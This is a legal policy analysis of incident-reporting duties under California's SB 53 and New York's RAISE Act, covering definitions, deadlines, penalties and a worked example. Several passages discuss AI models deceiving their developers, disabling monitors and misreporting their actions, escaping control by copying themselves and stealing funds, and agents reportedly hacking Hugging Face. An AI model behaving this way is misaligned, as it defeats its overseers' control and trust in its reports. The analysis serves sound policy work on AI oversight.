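# Critical safety incident reporting deadlines in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

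## The two laws and the forecast they are measured against

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are US state laws on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. California's SB 53 is formally called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which lawyers often shorten to TFAIA. New York's RAISE Act is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. Both require the companies that train these models to publish how they manage the gravest risks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The term covers four kinds of event, most of which involve actual harm. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, and both states require them to notify an authority within 24 hours if life is at imminent risk. California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and New York's go to a new office within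 the state's Department of Financial Services.

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Company lawyers study the reporting duties because their clients must meet them. Forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a few years are also interested in these duties, because they want governments to find out early if that starts to happen.

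### Who the laws cover

Coverage under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) starts with frontier models, which the law defines as general-purpose AI models trained using more than 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A processor that does a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many. Ten thousand such processors at full speed would need a little under four months. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adjust a finished model), so a company can exceed the threshold by adding heavy training to an older model.

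A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has begun training one and intends to use that much computing. A company therefore comes under the law before the training run ends. The definition does not require public release, so a model used only by the company's own staff also counts as a frontier model.

Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but in both states only large ones face a civil penalty for not reporting. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue would have to report incidents but would not face a civil penalty under either act if it didn't.

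New York uses the same two thresholds but adds a geographical limit that SB 53 lacks. The current RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". It exempts accredited colleges in the state, to the extent that they do academic research on AI, and a public research consortium called Empire AI. The geographical limit hardly matters for a model on general sale, since New Yorkers will be using it, but it could matter a good deal for an unreleased one. On a plain reading, a model that a company trains in Texas and uses only in its San Francisco offices is outside New York's law until somebody runs it in New York.

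The threshold is based on the computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. If better methods let a company match a frontier model's ability with a tenth of the computing, its model could be just as dangerous but fall outside both laws. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, though only the Legislature can change them.

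### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Both laws rest on one definition, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) repeats California's wording almost exactly. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material danger that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property damage or losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

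- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk does not count if it comes from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than another such model. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count either, nor does harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as a loss of property.

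The figures of 50 people and $1 billion refer to possible harm, so a catastrophic risk can exist before anyone is harmed. The harm must come from a single incident. If criminals used a model to commit a thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each, the frauds would not meet the threshold, even though their total would be twice that amount. The list also covers things a model does, so a model that had become far better at designing other AI systems would not pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense unless someone could foresee that ability leading to a weapon, an unsupervised attack or crime, or an escape from control, on the required scale.

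### How two states arrived at nearly the same text

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener with broader definitions than the present law. The Legislature passed it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put the report's recommendations into law. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators dated 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as relying on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

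Legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. According to the committee, amendments meant to answer the bill's opponents raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Other changes more directly affect what a state can learn from reports. Legislators limited certain categories of critical safety incident to events that result in harm, and folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. They also removed from the public disclosures developers' assessments of the risks from models used inside the company, including before any release. Cal OES receives confidential summaries of these assessments instead. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber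 of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups, including the state Chamber of Commerce, said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls it the first US frontier AI safety legislation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

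New York's legislature had by then passed its own law, the RAISE Act, from State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. That June 2025 version also had broader definitions than the present one. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the signing memorandum, in which Governor Kathy Hochul objected that this version would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

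Hochul's counter-proposal was SB 53 almost word for word. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* describes the bargaining that followed. The legislators won back their 72-hour deadline, instead of the 15 days Hochul had proposed from California's law, and got a new oversight office with wider authority than anything in that law. They lost a ban on releasing unsafe models and the cost test, which would have covered developers with large investments and little revenue, and companies in countries such as China, where revenue tends to be lower.

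Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The rewriting law, S. 8828, repealed the June 2025 text and replaced it with a new article. Legislators introduced it on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Bores presented the outcome as proof that states could go beyond SB 53. That is fair on deadlines, but the two states now define an incident the same way, so a kind of event that one law doesn't cover will generally not be covered by the other.

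### The legal position in December 2026

SB 53 has applied for eleven months, while New York is still hiring staff to run its law. New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust made its first full-time hire only in September, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act and said that hiring was under way, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

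The main threat to all of these is federal preemption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, issued about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, set out directives against what it called "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws. The directives included possible lawsuits against states, according to the law firm Davis Polk. However, an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. That takes an act of Congress, a federal regulation based on one, or a court ruling.

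Members of Congress made three attempts in 2026:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
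- On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would set uniform national standards for incident reporting, independent audits and risk assessment, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains.
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give Washington the power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

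None of these had become law by early December 2026, and no court was known to have ruled against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Both laws therefore stand, though it is uncertain for how long. The FRONTIER Act suggests that if Congress acts, it is more likely to replace the state reporting duties with a national one, with Congress or a federal agency setting the deadline and defining an incident.

A clause in SB 53 provides that the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Both states also let their offices accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own if it is substantially equivalent or stricter. In New York, a developer that uses a federal standard must send the state office a copy of each report at the same time as it sends the report to the federal authorities. SB 53 has no such requirement, so Cal OES could approve a federal standard and then stop hearing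 about incidents altogether. This is still hypothetical, since Davis Polk, writing after the March 2026 rewrite, found no federal incident-reporting standard to approve.

### The forecast

Short-timeline forecasters think that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, is likely within a few years. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, is one such forecast. These forecasters care about reporting laws because they expect the largest gains to appear first inside the companies, in models that the public has not seen. AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments. When a new model is much better at that work, the company benefits from using it in-house immediately, whereas releasing it requires more testing and enough computing power to serve customers, and lets competitors examine it. If the model also speeds up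 research, its successor may be running inside the company before the public has seen either. Outsiders would then be judging the state of AI from products that were already well out of date. Events could follow this order even if the forecasters are wrong about the dates.

Legislators in both states claimed that incident reporting does something close to what the forecasters want. According to a finding in SB 53, timely incident reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public, and S. 8828 includes a shorter version. Findings explain a law's purpose and impose no duties. Another California finding describes a more modest purpose for incident reporting, which is to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts", and a model that its developer has never released has none. The duty to report begins only when a critical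 safety incident has occurred, and a model can become much more capable without one. Could such a duty still reveal a fast gain in AI capability before anyone is harmed?

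## What must be reported, how fast, and to whom

Neither state requires developers to report every kind of trouble with a frontier model. The duty covers critical safety incidents only, and both laws define these with the same list of four events. In SB 53's definitions, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, the four are:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or altering or copying them without permission, if death or bodily injury results;
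- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A model's deception of its developer is the only kind of incident that can require a report when no people or property have been harmed.

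### Incidents that require harm

Under both laws, theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to a death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, out of the developer's sight and without its safeguards, so theft of the weights is one of the worst things that could happen to a frontier developer. Yet if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world and did nothing visible with them, the developer would have nothing to report under either law. The duty to report could arise months later, when the developer may have no way of knowing how the copy is being used. One injury is enough, even a minor one, but property damage does not count for this type of incident.

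SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition of a critical safety incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the enacted text, shows that this definition includes weight theft that results in "damage to, or loss of, property". It also covers general-purpose models below the frontier threshold. The wider definition only helps determine which employees are protected, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. It doesn't change what their employer must report. These employees can go to the state's Attorney General before an incident occurs if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

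Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about is the only entry on the list that property damage alone can satisfy. It clearly covers an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or costs more than $1 billion, in one of the ways the definition lists. Smaller disasters are harder to classify. Suppose a group uses a frontier model's expert help to make a nerve agent and releases it in a crowded station, but the agent works badly and kills three people. One could argue that the developer must report this because there was a real risk of more than 50 deaths and some harm resulted. But the definition refers to a risk of more than 50 casualties, so the entry may not apply when fewer occur. Neither law settles the question. The narrower reading seems more natural, though a developer that relied on it after three deaths would be taking a considerable legal risk.

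Staff of California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection seem to have had a broader reporting duty in mind. Their analysis for legislators gave "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of when a developer would have to alert the police. The enacted wording covers that example only if the weapon has already hurt someone. Neither act would require a developer to call the police if it found a customer halfway through making a pathogen, though it would have every reason to do so. A court interpreting SB 53 could give the committee's analysis some weight, but it would have to read "harm" very loosely to cover the committee's example.

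Neither law defines loss of control. The phrase clearly covers a model that escapes the systems its developer runs it on, and it may also cover one that stays there but keeps acting after staff have tried to stop it. In both cases, the developer must report the event as a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Suppose a model copied itself onto rented computers and paid for them by stealing from bank accounts, but no one was killed or injured. The developer would have to report this only if the thefts caused more than $1 billion in losses in a single incident, or if the model deceived the developer along the way and met the separate test for reporting deception.

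### Deception of the developer

The entry on deception does not require harm, but it has several other requirements. The model must have used deceptive techniques, so open disobedience is not enough. A model that uses the internet when its developer has forbidden it, in full view of the monitoring system, has not deceived anyone. If it then deletes the record, that probably is deception. The deception must also be aimed at the developer and its controls or monitoring, so a model that lies to a customer about a refund does not qualify, and neither does one that tricks another company's server into letting it in.

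Developers test for deception by setting traps, such as giving a model a reason and an opportunity to lie. The laws sensibly exclude what happens in such tests. Otherwise, the harder a company searched for deception, the more reports it would have to file. But the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and a test of a model's skill at hacking or chemistry is usually designed to elicit something else. If the model deceived its developer during one of those tests, the exclusion would seem not to apply, and the developer could have to report the incident.

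The requirement that the deception show "materially increased catastrophic risk" will probably decide most cases. Neither law gives a baseline for the increase, which could be the developer's previous assessment of the same model, an older model, or a world without the model. The developer must also connect what it saw to a foreseeable disaster involving more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. A model's single lie about whether it had run a software test would be hard to connect to a disaster on that scale. A pattern of hiding its actions from the people monitoring it would be easier to connect, because the definition lists evading the developer's control as one of the routes to catastrophe.

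The developer first decides on its own whether the risk has materially increased. If it concludes that the risk has not, it files nothing, and officials do not learn that the question came up. Members of the public in both states can also report incidents, but outsiders will seldom know about deception inside a company. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the definition had already excluded a hack involving OpenAI's models.

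California's SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving general-purpose models below the frontier threshold. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If a defence contract forbade a company to disclose an incident to anyone outside the federal government, the company could argue that it did not have to report the incident to Cal OES.

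### What starts each clock

A California developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours from either determining that a critical safety incident has occurred or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. It makes most sense to count from whichever comes first, because the words about reasonable belief would have no effect if a developer could always wait for its own determination.

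Both reporting periods begin when the developer discovers the incident, not when it occurs. The Assembly committee's synopsis of SB 53 gives the deadline as 15 days "of the incident", but the enacted text counts from discovery. If a developer takes two months to notice an incident, both periods start two months after it happened. Neither state legally limits how long discovery can take.

SB 53 does not define discovery. A developer could plausibly be said to discover an incident when it learns of the event, even if it has not yet determined that the event meets the legal definition, or only once it has established that every element of the definition is present. Route Fifty came close to the second, narrower reading when it described California's law as requiring a report only when an incident had "definitively taken place". That is a journalist's paraphrase, not the statutory wording, but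 a company's lawyers could well take the same position.

New York's reasonable-belief test leaves less room for delay because it depends on what the developer has learned, so a company cannot push back the deadline by putting off a decision about the incident. It is still somewhat unclear whose knowledge counts. If an engineer sees the decisive evidence four days before the legal department hears of it, the company will want to count from the later date and the state from the earlier one.

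The trigger for a deadline can matter more than its length. Suppose a developer learns enough on day 0 to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, then takes three weeks to confirm it. The New York report is due on day 3. The California report is due 12 days later, on day 15, under the broader reading of discovery, or 33 days later, on day 36, under the narrower one.

The difference is greatest for deception, the only kind of incident that can be reportable before any harm occurs. Staff might establish in an afternoon that a model had disabled a monitor and misreported its actions, then argue for weeks about whether this showed materially increased catastrophic risk. On the narrower reading of SB 53, the 15 days would not begin until they settled that question. New York's deadline would start running as soon as the facts supported a reasonable belief that the incident had occurred, including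 that it had increased the risk. For other kinds of incident, the developer also needs facts about the harm. A well-founded belief that somebody has stolen the weights does not start any deadline if there is no reason to think that anyone has been hurt.

### The 24-hour notice

Both laws also set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a developer discovers that a critical safety incident threatens someone with imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

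Both states have the 24-hour rule, although their other deadlines differ (15 days in California and 72 hours in New York). New York copied California's rule word for word, and Davis Wright Tremaine includes it in a summary of the rewritten RAISE Act. Some law firms' summaries leave the rule out. For example, O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives SB 53's 15-day deadline but not the 24-hour one.

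Both laws require the developer to send the notice to an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", including any police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The notice doesn't have to go to Cal OES or the New York office, though Cal OES could be appropriate in some cases, since it handles emergencies. For a cyberattack on a hospital, the appropriate authority might be the FBI, and for a release of a pathogen it might be the police together with a public health department. The committee justified this arrangement by saying that law enforcement can respond quickly and effectively in ways that Cal OES may not be able to.

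The emergency notice duty also applies only once something is already a critical safety incident. For three of the four kinds of incident, some harm must already have occurred. The law could require an emergency notice before anyone is injured only when a model has deceived its developer or when a catastrophe has so far damaged only property. The 24 hours run from discovery in both states. New York's reasonable-belief test applies to the 72-hour report but not to the emergency notice, so a developer could have to file the ordinary report before the emergency notice is due.

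The better reading of California's statute is that an emergency notice does not replace the ordinary report. The ordinary duty covers "any" critical safety incident, and the two communications go to different bodies for different purposes. The California committee's analysis explains that after alerting law enforcement, developers would "still have 15 days to report the critical incident" to the state. If the emergency notice were enough, Cal OES might never hear of the most dangerous incidents, because neither act requires law enforcement to pass the information on. The same reasoning applies to New York's statute, which has the same structure. There is some evidence for the opposite reading, since both statutes make the ordinary duty "subject to" the paragraph on emergencies, and the committee's shorter synopsis gives developers 15 days "unless" there is an imminent threat, so a cautious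 company would send both.

### What the state receives and what it can do with it

The table below compares the remaining rules. Its sources are the reporting section of SB 53 as Counsel Stack reproduces it, New York's Section 1422, and the penalty clause in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427 Violations* (2026).

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a report | Date; reasons the event qualifies; a short and plain statement of what happened; whether it involved internal use of a frontier model | The same |
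| Amendments | The developer may file an amended report if it learns more | The same |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the California Public Records Act | Exempt from the state's public-records law, including after the office sends a report to another government body |
| Onward sharing | Cal OES or the Attorney General may send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security | The office may send reports to other governmental entities and may consider the same risks. It must consider sending them to the Attorney General |
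| Yearly summary | From 1 January 2027: anonymised, aggregated information for the Legislature and Governor | From 1 January 2028: the same kind of information, plus any recommended changes to the law, for the governor and legislative leaders |
| Federal-equivalence option | A developer may follow an approved federal standard instead. Failing to meet that standard violates the state act | The same, but the developer must copy its federal incident reports to the office |
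| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large frontier developers only |
| Who can seek the penalty | The Attorney General only | The Attorney General; the act gives private parties no right to sue |

A report can be very short. The statute specifies only a short and plain statement, although the committee's analysis for California legislators at one point describes the report as containing "a detailed description of the event". Neither act requires the developer to name the model, describe what it can do, or explain how the company learned of the incident and what it has done since. The report must say whether the incident involved the developer's use of a model inside the company. Large developers also send both states periodic summaries of their assessments of the risk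 from internal use, separately from incident reports.

Amendments are optional, which matters more in New York because a company that has to file within 72 hours will often know little about what happened. It may choose not to add anything later. The New York office may be able to remedy this, since the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power and limits its rulemaking on incident reporting to approving federal standards. State officials advised by outside experts have recommended that California expand incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but the 18 November recommendations are proposals and do not change the present duties.

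California takes reports through a secure online portal. On its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES links to the portal and invites developers and members of the public to submit reports confidentially. The agency must review every report from a developer but may choose whether to review one from the public. New York has the same rule on review.

The California Legislature made the reports confidential because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This concern is reasonable, since a description of how a model got around its monitoring could help someone else make it happen again. Companies will also probably write more frankly if their competitors can't read the reports. But confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking whether developers are reporting properly. The statute permits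 Cal OES to share individual reports with the Legislature and the Governor, but requires only that they receive a yearly summary. This is weaker than the account in CalMatters (2025), which reported that the contents would go to legislators and the governor instead of the public, possibly with trade secrets removed.

The first of those summaries is not due until 2027, so SB 53 gives the public no way to learn during its first year whether Cal OES has received any reports. The summaries may not reveal much, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and a description specific enough to be useful could identify the company. If there were only one incident in a year, it is hard to see how an agency could aggregate it.

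New York has more freedom than California to share reports with other governments. SB 53 lists federal and California bodies as recipients but not other states, whereas the New York office may send reports to other governmental entities at its discretion. The office may also share the summaries of risk from internal use, which SB 53's sharing clause does not mention. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. A company's report filed in New York could then reach officials in states with no frontier AI law. A receiving state would need its own rule to keep the report confidential, since New York's exemption applies to New York's public-records law.

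The penalties are small for the companies that face them. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold for large developers, and many penalties would be lower because the amount depends on the severity of the violation. A lawsuit by a state attorney general would also bring bad publicity and might force the company to hand over documents, which probably deters companies more than the penalty does. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. It has no such exception for a missed report, so a developer that honestly but wrongly concluded that an event didn't qualify could still face a penalty. In both states, the reporting duties add to those under other laws, so a report to Cal OES would not satisfy, for example, a separate duty to notify people whose personal data had leaked.

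### One incident under both laws

A hypothetical example shows how the rules work together. In 2027, when both laws will be in force, a large frontier developer has offices in San Francisco and New York, and staff in both use its newest model. All times are Pacific.

Intruders copy the model's weights at 02:00 on Tuesday 6 April, and the company's security team finds out at 09:00 on Monday 12 April. The theft is very serious, but nobody has been hurt, so neither state's reporting deadline starts to run. The company would no doubt call the FBI, but neither act requires it to.

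At 14:00 on Monday 19 April, a cyberattack shuts down equipment at a hospital and a patient dies. The model theft is now a critical safety incident because it has led to a death, though the company doesn't know this yet. At 16:00 on Tuesday 20 April, the hospital's investigators send the company records that strongly suggest the attacker used the stolen model. The company now has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, so New York's 72-hour reporting period begins.

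The company's engineers confirm the match at 10:00 on Monday 26 April. They also find that the attackers are using the model to break into the systems of a second hospital, where patients' lives are at immediate risk. On the narrower reading of discovery, California's 15-day period and the 24-hour period in both states begin at this point.

| Duty | Clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York: ordinary report to the New York office | Tuesday 20 April, 16:00 | Friday 23 April, 16:00 |
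| Both states: notice to an appropriate authority | Monday 26 April, 10:00 | Tuesday 27 April, 10:00 |
| California: ordinary report to Cal OES | Monday 26 April | Tuesday 11 May |

The New York office would receive its report about four days after the patient's death. Cal OES might not receive one until 22 days after the death, five weeks after the theft. If a court decided that the company had discovered the incident on 20 April, when the hospital's records arrived, the California deadline would be Wednesday 5 May. The emergency notice is due after the New York report because the company did not discover the danger to the second hospital until the Monday. One message to the FBI would probably satisfy the 24-hour duty in both states, but the company would still owe its report to Cal OES.

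Whether the company has to report depends heavily on what happens to the patient. If the hospital had switched to backup equipment in time and nobody had been hurt, the company would have had no incident to report on 20 April, even if the attack had cost the hospital $40 million. Officials in both states could then have remained unaware that criminals had a working copy of a frontier model. A failed attack using the stolen model would be as much evidence of its ability as a fatal one.

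### The purpose the legislatures gave

Both legislatures justified these duties partly by arguing that reports would help the government understand AI capabilities. California found that reporting helps the government monitor, assess and respond to advanced capabilities. New York's shorter version of this finding, which also appears in *A. 9449*, the Assembly's version of S. 8828, mentions only monitoring. A separate finding in SB 53 goes further, stating that legislation is needed "to track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" and to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks.

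The finding about advanced capabilities could influence how a court reads the duties. SB 53 is to be construed liberally to carry out its purposes, so a judge deciding whether some deception showed "materially increased" risk could consider the finding and lean towards requiring a report. But the finding does not require a report without an incident, however capable an unreleased model becomes.

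## The view that reporting should be limited to serious harm

People who favour a narrow reporting duty worry that a wide one would overwhelm officials with minor reports, cost companies money, expose secrets and produce hurried accounts. Cal OES has come closest to stating this view officially. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A Cal OES official testified that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. A spokesperson told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

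Hardly anyone would want a reporting rule to cover a thief who tricks an accountant at an AI company into giving up a password, because the state would learn nothing about AI from the report. But a rule could exclude that kind of theft and still cover a company's own model breaking into another company.

The legislative record shows some support for a high reporting threshold. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, then more than 100 casualties, would cover "only the most dire situations". A letter from supporters praised the bill's "tightly defined set of critical safety incidents", but that set was wider than the present one. It included any theft of a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, any loss of control that damaged property, and deception of the developer, whether or not it increased catastrophic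 risk. Legislators added today's conditions by September, so the letter is weak evidence of support for those conditions.

### The evidence dilemma

A policymaker who acts early on a new technology has little evidence and may write useless or unnecessary rules, but one who waits for better evidence may act too late, especially if capabilities jump suddenly. The committee took this "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Newsom expressed both worries when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he also wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

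SB 53 was meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence now and leaving stricter rules for later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as building the evidence base for future regulation without freezing the technology. The American Enterprise Institute likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Both arguments favor disclosure over detailed technical rules, but neither is a reason to set a high bar for what companies disclose.

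The dilemma counts against a harm requirement, because the policymaker was trying not to depend on late evidence, and evidence that arrives after a death or injury is late. In July, before the amendments made harm a condition of most reports, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the aim of incident reporting as dealing with potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". The committee still used the same words in its September analysis.

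Defenders of the narrow duty can reply that SB 53 produces early evidence in other ways, through published safety frameworks, reports on newly released models and confidential summaries of internal-use risk. This reply works well for dangers that a company has thought to test for, but less well for unexpected ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, says that one benefit of incident reporting is that regulators can learn about harms without having to list them in advance. SB 53 gives up part of that benefit by tying catastrophic risk to a fixed list of things a model might do.

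### How many reports an office can use

The California report provides the best support for limiting the number of reports. Bommasani and colleagues warn that reporting systems in other fields have sometimes used criteria so inclusive that they "risk drowning signal in noise". They recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms so that reports are consistent and complete. They also say it is critical to weigh the reliability of reports against the resources needed to process them. This matters in California because Cal OES must review every report a developer files.

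Suppose five companies had to report every time a model got around a restriction, and each recorded 20 cases a week. Cal OES would receive 5,200 reports a year. About three full-time staff could read them at an hour each, but spending a day following up each one would take more than 20. The office could read everything and investigate only a few cases, but it would need enough detail to decide which ones, and SB 53 requires only a short and plain statement.

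So the number of reports is a real problem for a very wide duty, but a short list of reportable events does not have to be limited to harms. Theft of a frontier model's weights, for example, is presumably rare and fairly easy to define. If developers had to report every such theft, Cal OES would probably receive few extra reports, and those would contain information it badly needs.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made a better argument for requiring harm. It objected that companies could face liability for what a model might enable "rather than what it has demonstrably done", in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in July 2025. A death is usually easier to establish than a risk, but it can also be demonstrated that a model has disabled its monitoring. Under the later amendments, a developer must now judge whether the deception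 shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This probably reduces the number of reports, but it makes this part of the law less clear and each decision more subjective.

When reporting criteria are unclear, officials may not receive reports they should. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, that OpenAI did not report under the EU's rules. It suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason. This supports companies' requests for clear definitions, wherever the severity threshold is set.

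The California report recommended a narrow reporting duty only as a starting point. It said agencies should frequently review the incident reports they receive and revise the criteria, and it suggested giving agencies the authority to widen them. California adopted the narrow duty without that authority, so only the Legislature can add new kinds of incident.

An office also can't learn much if it receives few reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it had been "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local also quotes her as saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If Cal OES receives no reports, that could mean nothing reportable has happened or companies aren't filing, and a narrower duty makes it harder to tell which.

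### What reporting costs

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was excessive. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation, and enforcement only against material failures. A wider reporting duty would add to their concern, since a company that files more reports has more chances to make a mistake. However, the state could solve this by changing the penalties. The committee's July amendments set three tiers of penalty and gave companies 30 days to fix the least serious violations. By September the bill no longer included the tiers or the 30-day period, and had a single maximum penalty of $1 million.

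The California report illustrates the cost to government with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which could spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents. Bommasani and colleagues still think the benefits probably far exceed that cost. The figure is a poor guide to what California would pay, because CISA's programme covers critical infrastructure across the country, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. Bommasani and colleagues expect incident reporting to be comparatively cheap for companies too, because a company pays only when an incident occurs, and the state can ask for less paperwork about less serious events.

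The Hugging Face hack suggests that filing a report can take very little extra work. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the hack even though California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold. The company had therefore already done some of the work that a report to Cal OES would have required.

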